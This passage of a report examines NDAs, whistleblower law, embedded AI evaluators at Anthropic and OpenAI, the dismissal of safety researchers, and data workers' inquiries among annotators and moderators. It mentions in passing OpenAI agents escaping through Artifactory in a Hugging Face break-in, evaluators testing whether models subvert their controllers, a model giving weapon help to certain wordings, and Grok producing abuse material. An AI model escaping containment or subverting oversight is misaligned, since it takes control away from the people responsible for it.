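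Article 5 of the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive also allows workers to disclose a trade secret to their representatives, including unions, if the representatives need it to do their job. A works council studying the safety of its members' work could rely on this, but an academic it invited to help might not be able to. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects "facilitators", who help someone make a report in a work-related context. A colleague on a co-research team could count as one if she helped with a report to an authority or to the company.

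A research team might do better to run the inquiry through a union, begin with working conditions, and help members report serious dangers to a regulator before discussing them more widely. The researchers would lose some control over the research, but an engineer whose employer questioned her involvement could say she was discussing working conditions with her union.

### The researcher's own risk

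A researcher hasn't signed the engineer's NDA, but the company may still be able to sue him for persuading her to break it. The English case that established the principle, *Lumley v Gye* (1853), was about a theatre manager who lured an opera singer away from a rival. In California, the company would have to prove five things:

- it had a valid contract with the engineer
- the researcher knew about the contract
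- he acted deliberately to bring about a breach or disruption
- a breach or disruption followed
- the company suffered a loss

Recruiting people for a study because they are under NDAs helps the company prove that the researchers knew about the agreements. Refusing to look at the agreements may not protect the researchers, because English courts can treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. But a company can't base much of a claim on a term that the law won't enforce. If an engineer in California talks about her hours, she and the researcher are both fairly safe.

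A researcher could be separately liable under trade secret law, even before publishing anything. The Defend Trade Secrets Act counts inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy as an "improper means" of acquiring a secret.

The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to stop publication. In 1995, lawyers at the American broadcaster CBS stopped *60 Minutes* from showing an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson who had signed a confidentiality agreement. The lawyers feared that CBS would be sued for interfering with that agreement. CBS broadcast the full interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published his testimony from a court case. A university ethics board or a small union may be easier to deter, because it has much less money for lawyers than CBS had.

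A researcher who persuaded workers to break their agreements might argue that uncovering a grave danger justified it. In *Brimelow v Casson* (1924), an English judge excused a performers' association that had persuaded theatres to break their contracts with a touring manager, because he paid his chorus girls so little that some had turned to prostitution. Few defendants have won this way. The US Supreme Court gave publishers a more useful defence in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), when it protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call between union negotiators. But the host had played no part in the recording. Co-researchers help to produce the information, so they would find it harder to claim that they had only received it.

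An engineer who serves as a co-researcher carries both risks. She could break her own NDA by talking, and encourage a colleague to break his by asking. Alquati's young volunteers at Olivetti, who went off to question other workers and reported back, would need a lawyer's advice if they did the same at an AI company. (A court might also demand the team's notes.)

### Telling the public

Non-disparagement clauses mainly target public criticism, and the laws that override them seldom protect it. SB 53 covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but not to the public, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). Bloomberg Government's commentary therefore seems to overstate the law when it describes SB 53 as banning confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking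 publicly.

The EU directive protects public disclosure, but usually as a last resort. It covers a person who has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the deadline, or who has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It also covers someone with reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would put her at risk of retaliation or would be unlikely to get the breach dealt with. British law makes a comparable exception for an exceptionally serious failure.

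Everyone else relies on the company deciding that a lawsuit would look bad. That worked for Kokotajlo and, so far, for Liguori, but both had left their jobs and were well known by the time their former employers backed down. An unknown annotator has less reason to expect the same treatment, and even at frontier companies the dismissals of 2026 made staff wary.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

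AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could steal a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. A protected disclosure might also give a foreign government the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Describing a safety problem can be dangerous. An engineer may know that a model will help make a weapon if a user words the request in a certain way. The wording is the best proof that she's right, but publishing it would show other people how to get the same help. In May 2026, an engineer who announced how OpenAI's agents had got out through Artifactory would have revealed a flaw in software that other companies used.

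Annotators may also read users' private conversations, such as one in which somebody tells a chatbot about an illness or an affair. That person has not agreed to have it discussed in a workshop, and removing the name may not disguise a detailed story. The Olivetti practice of carrying one worker's account to the next would be hard to defend when the account includes such a conversation.

These are strong reasons for secrecy about code, weights, attack methods and users' data. They do not explain why OpenAI wanted to stop former staff from using public facts to criticise it, or why Google needed a clause that lasted for life. They are also fairly weak reasons for hiding how long a team had to run a test, whether anyone repeated it and who approved the release. An inquiry could ask only about matters like these and avoid technical secrets, but a broadly written NDA would probably still cover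 most of the answers.

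## What happens when employers control access and staff speak anyway?

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each invited outside researchers to study internal records and talk to staff. An engineer who talks to them takes a much smaller legal risk than she would in an Italian-style workers' inquiry, because she doesn't break her NDA by answering questions her employer has told her to answer. But the companies choose the outside researchers and can stop them from publishing some of what they learn. One OpenAI researcher also says he lost his job over how he dealt with the outside researchers.

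### METR at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, began an assessment at Anthropic on 12 August 2026. Anthropic's 15 October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), describes the team's access as "employee-like". The company supplied equipment and workspace for six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

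Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian, quotes the terms at more length. METR's staff get roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

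Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank can't choose its examiner, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably replace it. In METR's favour, donations fund it, although the companies it assesses give it access and free use of their models.

The first assessment took eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

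Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a far broader category than those in the October announcement. The assessment started two months before that announcement, so it may have run under older terms.

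Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A university researcher has little chance of seeing evidence that was withheld from a parliamentary committee.

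Redactions aren't always this damaging. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's risk reports and found five redactions. It judged that disclosing those passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. The company's power to redact also did not stop METR from disagreeing with it in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

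Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on verdicts like these. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so she wants the evidence itself made public so that other people can argue about it. If a workers' inquiry published its conclusions but kept its members' accounts private, readers would likewise have to rely on its verdict without seeing the evidence.

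### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is looking for signs that models try to subvert the people controlling them. METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

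Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How big is the team? | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Whom may it question? | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to it | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only if OpenAI knows |
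| What may the company remove? | Narrow categories, according to the October announcement; any non-public information in the November report | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Who publishes the result? | METR | Apollo, in two reports |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its own announcement.

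The rule about staff should worry an engineer most. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who thinks her managers ignored a warning would therefore have to let the company know she was talking to Apollo.

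Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible because one employee's recollection can easily be wrong. But if an engineer told Apollo that her team had to rush a test, Apollo would presumably have to repeat this to OpenAI to get it confirmed, and OpenAI could often guess the source from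 the short list of approved staff.

### What the visitors can find out

For some questions, an employer's permission is worth these restrictions. Engineers at Anthropic could have told an inquiry that their work felt faster, but not that model improvement had doubled in speed. Feelings about speed are also unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by about as much.

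Visitors can also study a model long before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it began much earlier in development. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the argument holds up, because the incident did begin during training. An inquiry without the employer's permission could obtain training records only if someone took them from the company.

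METR's access has improved, too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies, and each approved what non-public information METR could disclose. At Anthropic, METR could at least tell readers how much was missing. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that repeatable tests matter alongside access, but nobody outside can repeat METR's assessment from the published version.

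The visitors are more likely to miss things that nobody thought to ask about. Fifteen interviews may be enough to estimate how fast research is going, but they are a small sample of a company with thousands of employees. In an earlier review, METR interviewed "key employees", who are sensible people to ask about a known risk but are less likely to include the person who noticed something odd in a software service. Assessors at OpenAI can ask for employees by name, but they would first need to know about that person.

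OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The assessors are unlikely to interview annotators at outside contractors, even though these workers' ratings may have helped train the model.

The staff also don't choose the questions or decide what happens to the answers, which makes the visitors more like Olivetti's house sociologists than like Alquati. The visitors are more independent than those sociologists were, since METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic, and Apollo can tell readers what OpenAI wouldn't confirm. But an engineer who doesn't trust her employer might still prefer to say nothing to them.

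### Three dismissals over "sensitive information"

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals and said OpenAI had accused the researchers of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

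OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The researchers then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI replied on X on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

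The researchers deny wrongdoing. According to Koch and his co-authors, they do not believe that they dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Their individual explanations are quite different:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Talking to METR, he says, was his job.
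- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning comprehensible, so that people can monitor it. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because an IT error had left her with access to it, and reported this within minutes.

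Wang's explanation doesn't involve an evaluator at all, so OpenAI may have announced three separate cases as one.

By mid-October, OpenAI had not said what the information was, who received it or which policy the researchers had broken. Without those facts, an outsider can't tell who is right. The accounts may be partly compatible. Korbak could have had full authority to talk to METR and still have sent it something he should have held back, in which case OpenAI had a legitimate complaint. The policy may also have looked clear to the investigators but much less clear to Korbak, whose job was to answer METR's questions. Both sides may have good reasons to leave things out. OpenAI can't easily describe confidential information without revealing some of it, and the researchers may still owe the company confidentiality.

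Koch and his co-authors point out that two days before the dismissal, OpenAI's president had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissed man had been dealing with one. The timing was awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't prove a motive. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it evidently had no objection to METR itself.

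METR was at OpenAI by invitation, and Korbak says that talking to METR was part of his work. An academic running a workers' inquiry would have no invitation, and talking to her would not be part of her participants' jobs. If Korbak's account is right, an employee can lose his job over a conversation that the company asked him to have. If OpenAI's account is right, the company will enforce a limit on what staff may share, but neither staff nor researchers know exactly where that limit was in this case. Either way, an engineer would be wise to get permission in writing. OpenAI's approved list, despite its faults, may help because the people on it can cite it.

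In their letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had weakened the company's habit of open disagreement. This is plausible, but the researchers are hardly neutral, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. Not knowing which account is true gives employees enough reason to become more careful.

### The executive who opposed a product

An earlier case is just as hard to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its planned "adult mode". Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

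The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Raising objections is part of a safety executive's work, so a company that dismissed one would almost always do so within weeks of an objection. But a company that wanted to punish her would also have good reason to give a different explanation. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger whistleblower laws, concede that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. They think everyone still at the company will take this as a warning.

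### AIWI's collection of cases

AIWI, the organisation behind the anonymous survey of AI employees, has published a larger set of cases. It reviewed more than 70 and chose 22, six involving named people and sixteen involving anonymous ones. Not all of the 22 concern frontier AI. The named people include Frances Haugen, who released internal Facebook documents, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla.

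All six named people tried internal channels before they went outside the company, and AIWI finds that some change at the company followed in every case. The collection shows what can happen to people who speak, but it can't show how often it happens, because AIWI could only choose from cases it had heard about. It would miss someone whose manager ignored her and who then left quietly, or someone who got the problem fixed internally and never needed to go public. AIWI also campaigns on the issue, and it did not ask the companies for their side.

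Krupski's case is the bleakest. He won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but was still out of work when AIWI published his story. Three of the other five founded organisations that work on AI accountability. That is a good outcome, but an engineer who isn't well known probably can't count on it.

The sixteen anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all reached the public through journalists. Six concern OpenAI and five concern Elon Musk's company xAI. In one OpenAI case, insiders said that the company had cut safety evaluations for its flagship models from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. A workers' inquiry would look for facts like these, but the insiders disclosed them without one.

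According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team compared news stories based on leaks with this material to identify which employees had had access to the information. Co-research tries to produce detailed accounts of people's work, which would give a tool like this many details to match against company records.

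### How a company can punish someone

Companies have several ways to make speaking expensive, and engineers and annotators are not equally exposed to them.

Dismissal is the most visible response, and it mainly matters to engineers. A skilled engineer can often find another well-paid job, but she can no longer see what the company is doing, so a long inquiry loses most of what she could have contributed later. Dismissal also has a date and usually a stated reason, so she at least has something to dispute.

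Equity can keep an engineer quiet without anyone threatening her. She typically earns her shares in instalments over several years and loses any she hasn't yet earned if she leaves, so she has reason to avoid conflict with the company when a large instalment is almost due. Even the shares she has earned may be hard to sell while the company is private. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth 85 percent of his family's net worth by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. AIWI also cites a LessWrong post according to which such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released without announcing it, since OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms. Annotators rarely own shares, so this pressure hardly affects them.

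Blacklisting means that other employers refuse to hire someone because she has caused trouble. It is difficult to prove because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down. Blacklisting could explain Krupski's unemployment, but so could other things. Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, an informal blacklist among them would be effective, though they also compete hard for staff. On the annotators' side of the industry, Facebook moderators alleged in a 2023 lawsuit in Kenya that they had lost their jobs at the contractor Sama for trying to organise a union, and that the contractor that took over the work had then blacklisted them. FIAT could keep files on its own workers, but a client that hires several contractors could, in principle, keep a troublesome moderator out of all of them.

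Visas matter to both groups. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa who loses her job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave, and her family may have to leave with her. Even if her employer never mentions this, she might reasonably decline to join an inquiry that a colleague with citizenship would join. A study that recruited only people who felt safe would therefore tend to miss teams with many immigrants. Some moderators in Nairobi came from other African countries because contractors needed their languages, and they may face the same problem with much smaller savings.

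The most likely reprisal against annotators is an unannounced loss of work. The contractor doesn't renew the assignment, or the platform stops offering tasks. Annotators also lose work for ordinary reasons, when a project ends or a client changes its plans. If a contractor ends 40 assignments in a slow month, and one of the annotators had recently complained, she has almost no way to find out whether the complaint was a factor. Her case would probably never appear in a collection like AIWI's.

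Annotators have spoken out anyway. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI reported that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. Because so many people spoke, the company could not have stopped the story by cutting off one of them.

An inquiry could look for silent reprisals by recording how much work its members got before and after they joined, and comparing this with colleagues who stayed out. One person's lost hours would prove little, but a drop across twenty members that their colleagues didn't share would be hard to explain as a slow month. However, the inquiry would have to keep a list of its members, which could expose them to reprisals if their employer obtained it.

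## What have annotators' inquiries achieved under NDAs?

For years the Berlin sociologist and computer scientist Milagros Miceli interviewed people who label data for AI systems. Her research won awards, but the workers' conditions did not change. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli writes that she "built a career on those data workers' stories" and began to ask what the workers had got in return. In mid-2023 she began planning a project in which the workers would do the research themselves.

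The result, Data Workers' Inquiry, is probably the largest workers' inquiry in the AI industry. Miceli had trouble funding it because she wanted workers to be free to name the companies they worked for and to organise against them. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin eventually paid for it. Many of the workers who joined had signed NDAs.

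### How the project worked

In their 2025 method paper, Miceli and colleagues call their approach Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology. It combines Marx's inquiry with participatory action research, a tradition with strong Latin American roots in which communities study their own problems to change them. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers from ten countries took part and produced 21 works, including reports, comics, podcasts and films.

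Other accounts give different totals. The Data Workers' Inquiry website mentions 19 workers and nine countries, though it lists 24 works. Miceli and Dinika count 17 workers in *Data Workers' Inquiry*, and DAIR's *Dataworkers Inquiry* page gives 15. The project grew over time, so these figures are probably out of date.

Participants had to be data workers who were already involved in organising. The organisers preferred such people because they would know the risks and have contacts who could help. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that nearly everyone who took part was already unhappy enough with the industry to be doing something about it, so their accounts can't show how common the problems are.

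The work had four phases:

1. Recruitment. The organisers interviewed candidates, sometimes in groups, and discussed the risks. They offered to read through the contracts with them.
2. Research. Each worker or group chose a question and got training in research methods and an adviser from the organising team. They then interviewed or surveyed colleagues, or held group discussions.
3. Production. The workers chose a format and put the piece together, with paid help from illustrators or translators if they needed it. Local lawyers checked each piece before publication.
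4. Publication and action. The organisers put the piece on the website and supported any campaign that grew out of it.

The workers own what they made, and it appears under their names unless they prefer otherwise. The licence lets anyone reuse it if they credit the author. The organisers chose this licence partly because of the NDAs, since a journalist can quote a finished podcast without asking a frightened moderator to tell the story again.

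Each worker spent 50 to 70 hours on the project over two to three months, or up to four according to Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology*. Miceli and colleagues describe this as co-research. The project was closer to a workers' inquiry by Alquati's distinction because it was so short, though the organisers have kept working with many of the participants.

### Thirty-five euros an hour

The project paid its worker researchers €35 an hour, about what a German university pays an entry-level researcher and the most the organisers could afford. Each worker earned between €1,750 and €2,450. The workers also managed a separate budget for paying the colleagues they interviewed.

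The research pay was a lot of money in Nairobi. Gebrekidan (2024) reports in *Content moderation* that moderators at the contractor Sama started on about $1.50 an hour, or roughly 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month after tax. An hour of research paid more than 20 hours of moderating did, and 60 hours paid at least as much as seven months of moderating.

Paying less would have been hard to defend when the organisers earned German salaries. But a moderator who is behind on the rent may struggle to turn down seven months' wages, even if the project could get her sued. Miceli and colleagues worry about this inequality and admit that equal pay did not remove it.

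The payments could also matter in court, because a company suing the organisers for persuading someone to break an NDA would certainly bring them up. Paying for hours of research, whatever the research turns up, is much easier to justify than paying for information.

### The moderators in Essen

Three moderators at Telus Digital, a Canadian contractor with a site in Essen, Germany, reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for Meta. They adapted Marx's questionnaire to their job and used it to guide podcast interviews with colleagues. They named Telus and Meta, despite what Miceli and colleagues call "tight NDAs", because they wanted their demands to reach the right people.

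To protect themselves, the three used pseudonyms and had a producer distort their voices. They also recorded in German, since their accents in English might have given them away. German lawyers reviewed the podcast before it came out. The three belonged to ver.di, a large German union, but it gave them no legal protection, and they complained about this in the podcast.

Lais, Layla and Omar had good reason to hide. In *From Data Workers to Data Workers* (2024), they explain that many of their colleagues have residence permits tied to the job. Miceli told Dachwitz in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories* that another Telus moderator in Essen had suffered retaliation in 2023 after testifying to the German parliament about working conditions.

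The podcast's web page weakened their disguise by giving the year one of them joined Telus, and another's site and length of service. The three were also organised through the workers' council at their site, so Telus would have known roughly where to look for them. Miceli and colleagues don't report any action by either company, which may mean that the disguise worked or that neither company thought the podcast was worth a lawsuit.

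Staying anonymous also meant the moderators could not speak in person. The group put its demands in a letter to members of the European Parliament, and Miceli read it aloud at a hearing, so nobody there could ask a moderator a follow-up question.

### A named worker and an unnamed platform

Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, has done data work on online platforms for more than ten years while managing a chronic illness and caring for others. For her animated film, she consulted other Latin American workers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. According to Miceli and colleagues, she used her own name, but she and her peers decided not to name the platforms or the technology companies behind them.

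This let her testify at the European Parliament, which the Essen moderators could not do without revealing their identities. Because she did not name the platforms, each had less reason to pursue her or her peers. But no platform had to answer for what she described, and outsiders did not know which company to investigate.

Despite the plan to leave the company unnamed, Fuentes Anaya says in *Life of a Latin American Data Worker*, on the project's website, that she worked mainly for Appen, and she hopes her message will reach "intermediary companies like Appen". She may have changed her mind, or the decision may have applied only to the film. Either way, leaving a company's name out of a film does little to hide it if the accompanying text includes it. Researchers who want to hide a company's identity have to check every biography and press release as carefully as the work itself.

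### Ranta's zine

*The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024) tells the stories of eight women, including Botlhokwa Ranta herself, a South African who had moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi. Ranta names herself, Sama and Meta, but gives the other women pseudonyms. She had lost her job in the 2023 layoffs and refused Sama's severance package, so much of what she might have feared from the company had already happened.

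Ranta had joined the project with three co-workers, but they split up because they wanted to study different things and didn't always get on. She then collected many interviews about sexual violence and about migrant women's dependence on their work visas. Going back over these stories retraumatised her. The organisers brought in a trauma therapist for her and the other researchers, and Miceli wishes they had done so earlier.

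The pseudonyms hide the women's names from strangers, but probably not from Sama. One profile gives a woman's age, home town and number of children. Sama had somewhat more than 200 Facebook moderators in Nairobi, and Gebrekidan puts the number for a single African language at about 20, so a former manager might quickly identify her. Gebrekidan's report also gives the ages and nationalities of her pseudonymous colleagues. Such details identify people unless the author has changed them, in which case she should tell her readers.

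Ranta's research also led to the project's most concrete result. She found that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. She and the organisers raised money for passports and plane tickets, and eleven women got home.

### Who can afford to be named

Miceli told Dachwitz that most of the authors published under their real names. But Ranta, Gebrekidan and several other named authors had already left the jobs they described. The Essen moderators, who still worked for Telus, hid their identities, as did two workers in France who were writing for the platform Outlier and two moderators at a contractor in Berlin. Fuentes Anaya, however, used her name while still doing platform work.

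The age of an annotator's account may not matter much for working conditions, because a contractor that pushed people too hard in 2022 may well be doing the same today. It matters more for AI models, which companies replace every few months. Former annotators can talk more freely, but the models they helped train may be out of use. Current annotators, who might know about the next release, have to hide their identities.

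### "I work for a call centre"

Miceli told Dachwitz that some workers had not sought psychological or legal advice because somebody had told them it would break their NDA. Miceli and Dinika describe a woman who believed she couldn't tell even her psychotherapist what her job was. She said "I work for a call centre", so the therapist treated her without knowing that she watched graphic content for a living.

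Miceli doesn't say how many cases there were or who gave the workers this advice. The advice was probably wrong, at least about lawyers, but a worker who is afraid to ask a lawyer can't easily find that out. An NDA can therefore keep people silent well beyond what a court would enforce.

Sama's own counsellors were a poor alternative, because some of the Sama moderators who spoke to Gebrekidan suspected that the company had hired the counsellors to spy on staff.

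NDAs affected families as well. Michael Asia, a Kenyan father, worked for a company that paid him five cents a message to chat with lonely strangers, often sexually, under invented identities. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Asia (2025) recalls that he had to accept the NDA before he could continue with his application. He told another man that he loved him while his wife slept beside him, but he told her that he was handling technical support requests.

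### A map from public websites

From August 2024 to March 2025, the African Content Moderators Union worked with PersonalData.IO, a Swiss organisation that campaigns for people's rights over their data. They produced the map of Africa's data work industry and the questionnaire for its workers, and agreed on how to divide the project's money.

Pidoux and colleagues explain that they built the map from companies' own public websites, and that workers knew where to look. Contractors change their names, and some advertise only "call centre services" while their staff label data or moderate posts, but people who have worked there know what the phrase covers. This is a clever way to use the knowledge of people who have signed NDAs, because the published facts come from the companies themselves. A company might still argue that its former employees had confirmed something confidential, but its case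 would be weaker than if they had leaked a client list.

The method did not catch every error. The paper lists one contractor, Africashore, as having more than three million employees, which would make it one of the largest employers in the world. It lists Teleperformance Nigeria as having 410,000, which looks like Teleperformance's worldwide headcount. Workers can correct a mistaken office location through discussion, because one of them has probably been there, but none of them could have counted a multinational's staff.

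The questionnaire provides some of the few figures on how NDAs affect this workforce. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 52 reported fear of reprisals for speaking up and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements. More people complained about low pay (56) and emotional stress (54).

Pidoux and colleagues don't claim their sample is representative. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were out of work, and only three had worked purely as data labellers. Nearly all of those who gave a location were in Kenya, and most of those who named an employer had worked for Sama. The survey is therefore mainly about former moderators at one or two contractors in Nairobi. An annotator who rates chatbot answers from home could have quite different problems.

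This project's findings are very similar to those of Data Workers' Inquiry, but they aren't independent confirmation. Four of the five union members who co-wrote the paper have also published with Data Workers' Inquiry, and both projects draw on a small circle of people in Nairobi who know one another and have fought the same companies.

### What changed afterwards

Thousands of people watched the online events of the Data Workers' Inquiry, and data workers from the project testified at the European Parliament. Miceli and colleagues say the findings have directly informed policymakers, but they don't name a law or company policy that changed as a result.

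The project was more useful to people trying to organise. It supported the workers' council at Telus and helped launch an association of data labellers in Kenya. Gebrekidan and another worker researcher, the clinical psychologist Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, also co-wrote *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper on moderators' mental health.

Miceli writes that the project "didn't fix data work or change the AI industry" and that solidarity, which was all the organisers could offer, "felt thin".

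The African Content Moderators Union has had a harder time. It used the map to get press coverage, but Pidoux and colleagues report that problems with the local government have kept it from registering formally and therefore from accessing independent funding. They add that the industry has blacklisted several of the union's spokespeople and that at least three lack stable work. Anyone who asks workers to put their names to an inquiry should probably plan to support them for much longer than seven months.

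Sama responded faster to ordinary journalism. Gebrekidan writes that after *Time* magazine reported on the Nairobi moderators, Sama warned its staff not to talk to the media, sent warning letters and cut their wellness breaks. It also raised their pay from 40,000 shillings a month to 60,000. A year later it announced that it was laying off the moderators.

### Arguments inside the project

Although the project was based on Marx, one of the worker researchers supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism. Miceli and colleagues ask, without answering, whether they had been wrong to assume that workers would share their principles and whether the method should make room for people who don't.

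A workers' inquiry into AI risks benefits greatly from recruiting people who disagree with its politics as well as people who agree. If a socialist and an admirer of free markets both report that a contractor told them to skip a check, it's much harder to dismiss the report as propaganda.

The organisers also had doubts about editing. Some authors had never written anything similar, and Ranta felt overwhelmed by her interviews, so the team helped with structure and hired a copyeditor. Miceli writes that every edit she suggested "felt like a small betrayal" because it might make the work tidier and less true to its author. A safety researcher would worry, more practically, that an editor might cut a dull detail about a rating tool because it slowed the story.

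The workers didn't always see themselves as one group. Some Kenyan moderators called themselves tech workers, while German moderators insisted they were data workers because their decisions train AI. A group of labellers on online platforms distanced themselves from both, since they thought moderators had better protection. University colleagues asked Miceli's team what it had contributed if the workers had done all the research.

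### How much of this is about AI risk?

The published works are overwhelmingly about pay, trauma, insecurity, surveillance at work and attempts to organise. Of the 24 works on the website, roughly eight also touch on how an AI system or a moderation service affects the public. None of the website's descriptions of these works mentions a failed safety test or a dangerous ability in a particular model.

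Gebrekidan's report has some of the most useful safety information, though it concerns Facebook rather than a chatbot. Moderators had to deal with each item within 50 seconds. At that pace, one person reviews 576 items in an eight-hour shift and a team of 20 reviews about 11,500. Gebrekidan, who is from Tigray in Ethiopia, was reviewing images of the war there and sometimes recognised the places and people. Miceli says the platforms hired too few moderators to stop incitement during that war, and that the consequences included lynchings. A moderator can establish how many colleagues she had and how fast they worked, but showing that a particular post led to a killing would take other evidence.

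A separate DAIR study gives a better idea of what moderators know that their employers miss. allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* reports that the research team included former moderators. The researchers had several people label the same posts, including one that described Tigrayans as cockroaches. An annotator who had been in Tigray during the communications blackout missed the context, but another, who lived abroad and had been archiving hateful posts, quickly recognised the post as genocidal. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms failed to adequately moderate genocidal content during Tigray war*, the researchers also interviewed 15 professional moderators and concluded that hierarchy, working conditions and inflexible policies stopped them from raising disagreements like this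 one.

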